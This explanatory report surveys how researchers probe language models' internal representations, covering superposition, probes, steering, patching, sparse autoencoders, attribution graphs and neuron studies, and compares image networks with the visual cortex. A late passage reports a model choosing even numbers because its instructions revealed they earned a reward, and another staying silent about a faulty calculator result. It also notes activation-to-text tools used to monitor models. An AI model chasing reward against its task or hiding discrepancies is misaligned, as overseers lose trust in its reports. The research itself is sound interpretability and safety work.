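# How large language models represent the state of the world and themselves

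## What it means for a language model to represent something

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The simplest models are trained only on text, yet researchers have found patterns in the numbers inside them that match the pieces on a game board, the streets of Manhattan, the truth of statements and the character whose voice the model is writing in. Whether such a pattern counts as a representation depends partly on how the model works and partly on how "representation" should be defined.

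### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each word in this sentence can be one token, but a longer word such as "statistical" may become two, "stat" and "istical". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, the list has 1,600 entries. The model keeps one vector at every token position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

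Attention moves information between positions. A component called an attention head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head compares the query there with the keys at *t* and all earlier positions, and better matches get larger weights. The weight that position *t* gives to position *s* is softmax(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result to position *t*. If the query at "is" matches the key at "Poland", the head moves information about the country to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

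The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Feed-forward layers often supply stored facts. In the example, one of these layers could turn information about Poland into information that favours "Warsaw".

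Neither part overwrites what is already there. Each adds its output to the vector at that position, and this running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, leave out a rescaling step and write the stream after layer ℓ as

*h*ℓ = *h*₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feed-forward output),

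where *h*₀ is the vector the model looked up at the start. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of single components, and this makes it a convenient place to look for representations. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To write more than one token, the program appends the chosen one and runs the model again.

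The network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the parameters, which are the entries of the matrices, stay fixed once training ends.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token in an enormous number of passages, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner the text suggests. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training uses that network's ratings as the reward. By default, a post-trained model plays one character in conversation, the Assistant.

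### Features and superposition

A single artificial neuron, whose activation is one number in a vector, often responds to several concepts that look unrelated. Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features, which are properties of the input or situation that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, in an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

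If a feature has direction φ, the dot product φ · *h* measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation vector *h*, and adding a multiple of φ to *h* should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. In the strongest version of this idea, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law, because researchers have also found features that form curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

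A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text would have use for far more features than that. Superposition is the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. The simplest case has three features, A, B and C, in a plane. Draw them as three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network stores a situation by adding the arrows of the features that are present, and reads each feature back with a dot product:

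| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A occurs alone, the network can recover it perfectly by treating negative readings as zero. When A and B occur together, each halves the other's reading. When all three occur together, they cancel and every reading is zero. Five arrows in the plane, 72 degrees apart, introduce another kind of error, because one active feature produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours even when they are absent.

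Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, which stored more extra features as sparsity rose and arranged them in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper suggests that some of this regularity may be specific to its toy model. Spaces with more dimensions contain a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two interfere only a little. The idea that large language models rely on superposition is widely held but remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several concepts are weak evidence for it, since they can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

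### World state and self-model

This report focuses on features that represent the world state or the model itself. The world state is the set of facts about a situation that hold at a given point in a text or game. After "The cup was in the kitchen. Maria carried it to the garden", the world state includes the fact that the cup is in the garden, and it will change if Maria moves the cup again. A self-model is a model's internal information about what it knows, which character it is playing or what it is currently computing. For example, an activation pattern that differs between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot would be part of a self-model.

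The term "representation" implies nothing about consciousness. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which much of the current debate draws on, sets consciousness aside at the start and deals with states like those that adjust a person's gait on a crowded pavement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise treats unconscious cognitive maps, rather than conscious perceptions, as the standard case. A self-model in this sense is information that a system contains and uses about itself.

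### Four conditions for representation

Engineers often call any activation vector a "representation", which makes the claim that models have representations true and empty. Philosophers of cognitive science want the word to explain something. Their proposals can be arranged as four conditions, each asking for more than the one before, for saying that a model represents X:

1. Decoding: an observer can work out X from the activations.
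2. Structure: relations among the activations mirror relations within X.
3. Use: the model relies on those activations to produce its output.
4. Error: the activations can be wrong about X, in a way that explains the model's mistakes.

A property X can be decoded from a model's internal state R only if R carries information about X. Smoke carries information about fire because learning that there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire. The standard measure is mutual information, *I*(R, X) = *H*(X) − *H*(X | R), where *H*(X) is the uncertainty about X and *H*(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. An evenly split yes-or-no property has an uncertainty of one bit. A state that settles it carries the full bit, and one that allows a correct guess nine times in ten carries about half a bit. Researchers usually test for such information with a probe, a small classifier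 trained to read X from activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that this method fits a long philosophical tradition of explaining representation through information. But information is too common to be sufficient for representation. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, though nobody would call it a map of the ink.

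A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that a relation among the states matches a relation among the things. The classic example is the rat hippocampus, where each place cell fires at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing matches the layout of the surroundings. Language models also show such correspondences. Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour chart and found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, an effect that was modest but statistically significant.

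Such matches are easy to find, however. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing. In a more realistic example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one can define a relation among the calls that matches how high off the ground each predator is usually found. But no monkey compares the calls to learn about height. A yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, has hardly any structure to mirror, so the condition rules out little.

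A map differs from pebbles in that somebody can navigate by it. Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable when the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states and the matching relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. The correspondence helps to determine what the states represent when it also directly explains how the system manages those tasks, rather than explaining it through some other match. The rat's place cells seem to meet these conditions. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through the place cells while the animal is at rest and uses the links between them to pick the shortest way to food.

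Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to text models and splits it into two questions: whether later processing responds to the internal relation, and whether the model's success depends on how well that relation matches X. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first. When a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the model's leading prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and the prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the model uses a relation between vectors, which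 no probe could have shown.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong answers an old puzzle. Suppose an internal state responds to horses, and also to the occasional cow seen at night. We would like to call the second response a mistake, but if the state means whatever it correlates with, then it means "horse, or cow at night" and is never wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, argues that all methods based on correlation have this problem. Under these methods, a network's horse feature might look like a mix of several concepts when it has one meaning and sometimes misfires.

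A state can be mistaken only if there is a standard it can fail to meet, and that standard usually comes from history. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, a habit that survived because those things tended to be food, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake. Many philosophers required the history to be evolutionary, which would exclude language models. Shea's theory also allows a history of learning from feedback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds the theory useful for machines for this reason, since training supplies that history.

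A model's errors can be evidence of what it represents. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an invented example in which a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, which researchers can test by correcting only that internal state and seeing whether the model's judgement changes. Shea adds that errors should spread in a predictable direction. If a system works out a surface's motion from the colours of its patches, an error about colour will lead to an error about motion, but an error that starts at the motion stage will not affect the colours. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, give this kind of explanation for a model trained on taxi routes, tracing its illegal turns largely to interference between superposed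 features.

Yetman would drop the condition. A driver who reads a good map upside down will get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Yetman instead requires that a state carry usable information about X and help cause robust behaviour related to X. This seems right as a point about definitions, but the condition is still useful as a standard of evidence, because a chance correlation will rarely predict which mistakes a model makes and which corrections fix them.

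### The case for surface statistics

Sceptics hold that language models rely on the surface statistics of text and don't need to represent what the text describes. In its crude form, this view treats a model as an enormous look-up table that pairs remembered inputs with outputs. Such a table fails on any new input, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 13. Patel and Pavlick tested a language model on new inputs by giving it sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asking it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, which preserved the relations between colours but gave every code a name it was unlikely to have had in the training text. Memorised pairs cannot explain why the model then scored 36%, compared with 13%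 when the pairings were random.

A better version of the sceptical view is consistent with this result. Text is about the world, so the statistics of text mirror the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly follow how the colours look, so a model that captured only those patterns would still acquire activations that resemble colour space. The sceptic can grant that the activations meet all four conditions (they carry information, have structure, drive the output and are sometimes wrong) and still hold that they represent only how people use words. Bender and Koller illustrated this intuition in 2020 with a thought experiment. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders convincingly. It has never come across a coconut, and nothing in the signals connects the word "coconut"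 with coconuts.

Williams replies that training on text does not show that a model represents only text, because the model might use facts about the world to predict words. To continue a passage in the voice of someone bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce errors. Training also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A base model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still be predicting what people write, as its training rewarded, but a model that post-training had rewarded for correct answers would be making a mistake. Post-training therefore further encourages a model to track the facts themselves, though it does not guarantee that any particular feature does so.

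An experiment could in principle decide between the two accounts by using cases where facts and word statistics differ. "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the common word pairings more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Performance has to be measured by text prediction for a base model, and by the number of correct answers for a model trained to give them. The closest existing experiment in Williams's survey, on the locations of cities, varied only the fit with real geography, so it could not show which of the two structures the model was using.

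## How researchers read and test internal representations

Researchers need tools for both reading and changing a model's activations, because decoding a property from them doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Probes and differences of means

A linear probe takes the activation vector *h* from one layer and token position and computes the probability that some property holds:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

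To train a probe, researchers run the model on passages whose labels they know, save the activations, and adjust the vector *w* and the number *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. This doesn't change the language model. They then test the probe on passages it wasn't trained on. If the property is a quantity, such as a city's latitude, they leave out σ and fit *w* · *h* + *b* to it directly.

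A difference of means gives a direction with no fitting at all. Researchers average the activations over passages that have the property and over passages that lack it, and subtract:

*d* = μ₊ − μ₋.

Both methods also pick up any other difference between the two groups. If the passages where a cup is in the garden are also longer, *d* is partly a direction for length.

In a small example, a toy model's activations have two entries, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The model has read four passages about a cup and must finish each with "garden" or "kitchen". Its later layers give each word a score. The score for "garden" minus the score for "kitchen" is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − 3, so the model answers "garden" when this difference is positive.

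| Activation | Where the cup is | Probe: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2 | Model: *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | garden | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | garden | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | kitchen | −2 | −4 |
| (−1, 1) | kitchen | −2 | −2 |

The activations average (2, 2) for the garden passages and (0, 0) for the kitchen passages, so *d* = (2, 2). A probe with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −2 points in the same direction as *d* and classifies all four passages correctly, with a probability of 0.88 for "garden" in the first two rows and 0.12 in the others. Subtracting *d* from the first activation turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). The probe's probability for "garden" falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the model's own probability of answering "garden" falls from 0.88 to 0.02, so the edit flips the model's answer.

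Suppose the activations also had a third entry, equal to 1 for garden passages and −1 for kitchen passages, and the later layers ignored it. A probe that read only this entry would always be right, but changing the entry would not change the model's answer.

### Why a good probe can mislead

A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, so that its accuracy reflects its own training more than the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged 7 and "run" 3. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes and probes with an extra layer did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the larger probes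 did much better on the random tags, which made their high scores on the real task weaker evidence about the model.

A selective probe can still detect information the model doesn't use. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six open Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes could pick out the right answer almost perfectly in every model, but the models' own outputs improved much later. The 12-billion-parameter model's answer scores ranked a correct case above an incorrect one 52% of the time early in training, barely better than chance, and 91% of the time at the end.

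Xun also pushed the activations along each probe's direction and compared the effect with pushes of equal size in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones. In four early cases it made the answers significantly worse. A direction that is good for reading information can therefore be useless for controlling the model's answers. The models may still have used the information in a different direction or at a different layer. Probes that succeed so early may also be reading something simple about how the prompts look.

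### Steering and patching

The push in these experiments is an example of steering, which replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs. The vector *v* can come from a probe, a difference of means or one of the feature-finding methods below, and α sets the strength. Researchers compare the resulting change in the model's output with the change from a random vector of the same length. If α is too small, the output doesn't change. If it is too large, the activations end up far from those the model normally produces, so strange output is weak evidence of how the model usually works. Directions also differ in how much of the later network they affect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour.

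Activation patching avoids artificial vectors by taking the replacement from another run. Researchers give a model "The capital of Poland is" and save its activations. They then give it "The capital of China is" and, at one layer and position, swap in the saved vector from the first run. If the answer moves from "Beijing" towards "Warsaw", that vector carries information that affects the answer. Researchers usually measure the move using the score for "Warsaw" minus the score for "Beijing". If this difference is 4 in the Poland run, −4 in the China run and 2 after the swap, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points separating the two runs, or 75%.

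Patching a whole vector transfers everything in it, so researchers can tell where the information is but not which feature represents it. A patch with no effect is ambiguous, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

Path patching narrows the swap to one connection. Suppose researchers suspect that attention head A affects the answer through a later head, B. They give B the input it would receive if A's output came from the Poland run, while every other component still receives A's output from the China run. If the answer still changes, the route from A to B matters. There are an enormous number of possible routes, so researchers need a good guess about where to look. A route that looks unimportant by itself may also matter in combination with others.

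### Lenses, autoencoders and transcoders

Unlike these methods, the logit lens doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It multiplies the residual stream at any layer by the matrix the model normally applies only after the last layer, which yields a ranking of words for that layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used it in their experiment on capitals. The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode words in the same directions as the last layer, and in early layers its rankings are often nonsense. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, and the J-lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later. All three lenses describe an activation in single tokens, so they are better suited to ideas like "Texas" than to ideas like "the user is probably joking".

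Sparse autoencoders look for the features themselves, using a second network with many more units to separate features that are in superposition. The autoencoder takes an activation *h* and computes

*f* = *g*(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*₁) + *b*₂), and then ĥ = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*₁,

where *g* is typically the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* may be eight or more times as long as *h*. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to *h* as possible while penalising the autoencoder for using many entries of *f* at once. Each entry then becomes a candidate feature, with a column of *W*ₔ as its direction, and researchers name it by looking at the passages that activate it most.

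The names can be wrong, and the reconstruction is never complete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The penalty on active features also distorts what the autoencoder learns. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list two known faults: splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower features, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one applies. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might miss "short" because "short" has a feature of its own.

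A sparse autoencoder describes what is in an activation at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore use its features in place of the layer's computation and trace how one feature leads to the next.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a method for tracing circuits. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substituted it for the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To correct for this on a given prompt, they fixed the attention weights at their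 values from the original run and added error terms for whatever the transcoder had missed. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

With the attention weights fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the later feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the possible answers. Researchers then prune the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings by hand.

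Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate step, which the model would not need if Dallas and Austin appear together often enough in text for it to link them directly. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, these two groups raised the score of "Austin", partly through a further group of features that favour that word. A weaker shortcut also ran directly from Dallas to this last group, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

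Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step by replacing it. They ran a matching prompt about Oakland, which the model completed with "Sacramento", and found features for California in the same role as the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. They then reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features switched off and the California ones switched on, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others.

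The swap is much better evidence than the graph. The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked for a capital, so the change in the answer had to come from the middle step, and the later layers named the capital of whatever state or empire they received. The researchers also ran the experiment on the original model, which matters because a cross-layer transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong steps. Each of its features can write to many layers, so training may encourage it to replace a chain of steps with several single steps in parallel.

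An attribution graph can miss much of a computation because it leaves the error terms and the fixed attention weights unexplained. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the attention weights in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The return to neurons

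Researchers developed many of these methods because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons, because many studies tested the output of a feed-forward layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The natural units are the values just before that matrix, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

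The team tested this on sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They chose a set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and replaced the activation of each remaining neuron with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from the mixed outputs had to be about a hundred times larger. With a better way of estimating each unit's effect, neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features.

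They then repeated the Dallas experiment on an assistant version of the same model. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 of these by hand. The 23 fell into the same kinds of groups as in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering any of the six groups except "state" changed the top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. A different model and a different method led to the same intermediate step, which is encouraging, although the researchers knew which groups they were looking for.

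*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each input raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Another model, given a short written description of a neuron, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions did less well on the harder test of predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each word.

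In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. These questions seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Part 2*, they found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

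In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The neuron results don't settle the question. Even if every neuron has one clear role, features can still interfere in the residual stream, because it has fewer dimensions than each layer has neurons. In GPT-2 XL, each layer has 6,400 neurons and the stream has 1,600 dimensions.

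### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, and teaches the second to reconstruct better. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

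FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even without meaning what it seems to mean. For example, the two copies might have developed a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. False statements are a more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable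 than those about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have nothing comparable for checking a description of what the model is planning or suspects.

Researchers can partly test a description of a model's activations by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". The steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. The model was supposed to give an odd number,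 but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit supplied no number to repeat.

Descriptions may be most useful as a source of hypotheses to test with slower methods. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

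The appeal of such tools helps explain why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and partial answers had become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and people investigating misbehaviour need to know what a model was computing when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models,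 but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

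## Vision networks and the visual cortex

Researchers studied the internals of image networks before those of language models, and they could compare image networks with the brain's visual cortex. In 2014, several teams reported that networks trained to recognise objects develop layers that resemble stages of the visual cortex, even though the networks never receive any brain data. These comparisons use methods much like probes and share one of their weaknesses, since a network's activations can predict a brain's responses even if the two work differently.

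### The ventral stream

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the primary visual area (V1), at the back of the head. From there, the ventral visual stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in V1. A simple cell responds to an edge at one angle in one place, while a complex cell responds to such an edge anywhere within a small region. They proposed that each complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells. Later modellers extended this idea to the whole stream, with each area combining the previous area's detectors into more complex and more tolerant ones. In IT, some cells respond to faces or chairs across many positions, sizes and angles.

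In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested how much this tolerance helps in recognizing objects. They trained linear classifiers to sort images into eight categories using only recordings from monkeys' brains. When the objects always appeared at the same size, position and angle, classifiers using recordings from either V4 or IT were as accurate as people. When these varied widely, classifiers using IT recordings still matched people, but those using V4 recordings were far less accurate.

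### How a convolutional network detects a car

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. In the first layer, for a black-and-white image, the filter's output at position (*x*, *y*) is

*a*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*b* + the sum, over positions (*i*, *j*) in the filter, of *w*(*i*, *j*) · *p*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*)),

where *p* is the brightness of a pixel, *w* and *b* are learned, and *g* typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a filter three pixels wide and three high, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, and let *b* be zero. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, it gives 3. Over a uniform patch it gives 0, and over the opposite edge the sum is −3, which *g* turns into 0. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, much like a simple cell. A pooling step may then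 keep only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so that the response survives small shifts, as in a complex cell. The next layer applies filters to the outputs of this one and can detect combinations of edges.

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI traced such combinations in Google's image network InceptionV1 (*Zoom In*, 2020). Its early layers detect edges and then curves. A detector for a long curve has positive weights on detectors for shorter curves that lie along it, and negative weights on detectors for curves that bend the other way. Later layers detect textures such as fur and parts such as eyes and snouts, which the network combines to detect a dog's head.

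One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars. Its strongest inputs come from three neurons in the layer before, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The filter has a separate weight for each position, and these weights show that windows raise the car neuron's activation in the upper part of the filter and lower it in the bottom part, while wheels do the reverse. The neuron therefore detects windows above wheels, rather than any picture that contains both. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, an example of superposition.

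This explanation depends on the neurons being named correctly. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) says that the weights make sense only to someone who already understands the neurons they connect. If the wheel neuron responded to any dark circle, the circuit would detect a broader category than cars. Olah's team checked the names by generating images that strongly activate a neuron and by looking at photographs that do the same.

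### Two ways to match a network to a brain

Encoding regression predicts brain responses from a network's activations. Researchers show the same *n* images to an animal or a person and to the network. They put the activations from one layer in a matrix *X*, with a row for each image, and the brain responses in a matrix *Y*. They then look for the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

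where λ discourages large weights, and test the predictions on images they held back. This is a linear probe whose target is the activity of a neuron. Some studies leave out the second term and use ordinary linear regression.

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and no model of the image can predict that variation. The noise ceiling is the best score that the noise allows. Researchers estimate it from repeated showings and often divide by it:

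explained variance = *r*² / *c*,

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses and *c* is the share of the recorded variance that repeats. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.72, the model explains 0.36 / 0.72, or 50%, of what it could explain.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights from network to brain. For every pair of images *i* and *j*, researchers calculate how different the two activation patterns are:

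*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − correlation(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers build one table of dissimilarities between pairs of stimuli from the network's responses and another from the brain's, then compare the two tables, usually by the rank order of their entries. Suppose the brain's dissimilarities are 0.2 for a car and a lorry, 0.7 for a lorry and a cat, and 0.9 for a car and a cat, while the network's are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. A common estimate of the noise ceiling for RSA is how well one person's table agrees with the average of everyone else's.

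### The studies of 2014

Yamins and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images of computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in V4, and used the same images to test thousands of small convolutional networks. Networks that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those the team had optimised for categorisation. The best of the optimised networks predicted IT responses as well as networks the team had selected for predicting them.

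The team then built a larger, four-layer network and optimised it on different objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer did. Category information could not account for these results, because a hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4.

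*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014), from the same laboratory, compared how useful IT and the networks are for recognising objects in 1,960 images from seven categories. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used 80 recording sites and 80 network features at a time, and added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings. The best network equalled IT, and all three modern networks beat V4. An older model inspired by the brain did barely better than chance.

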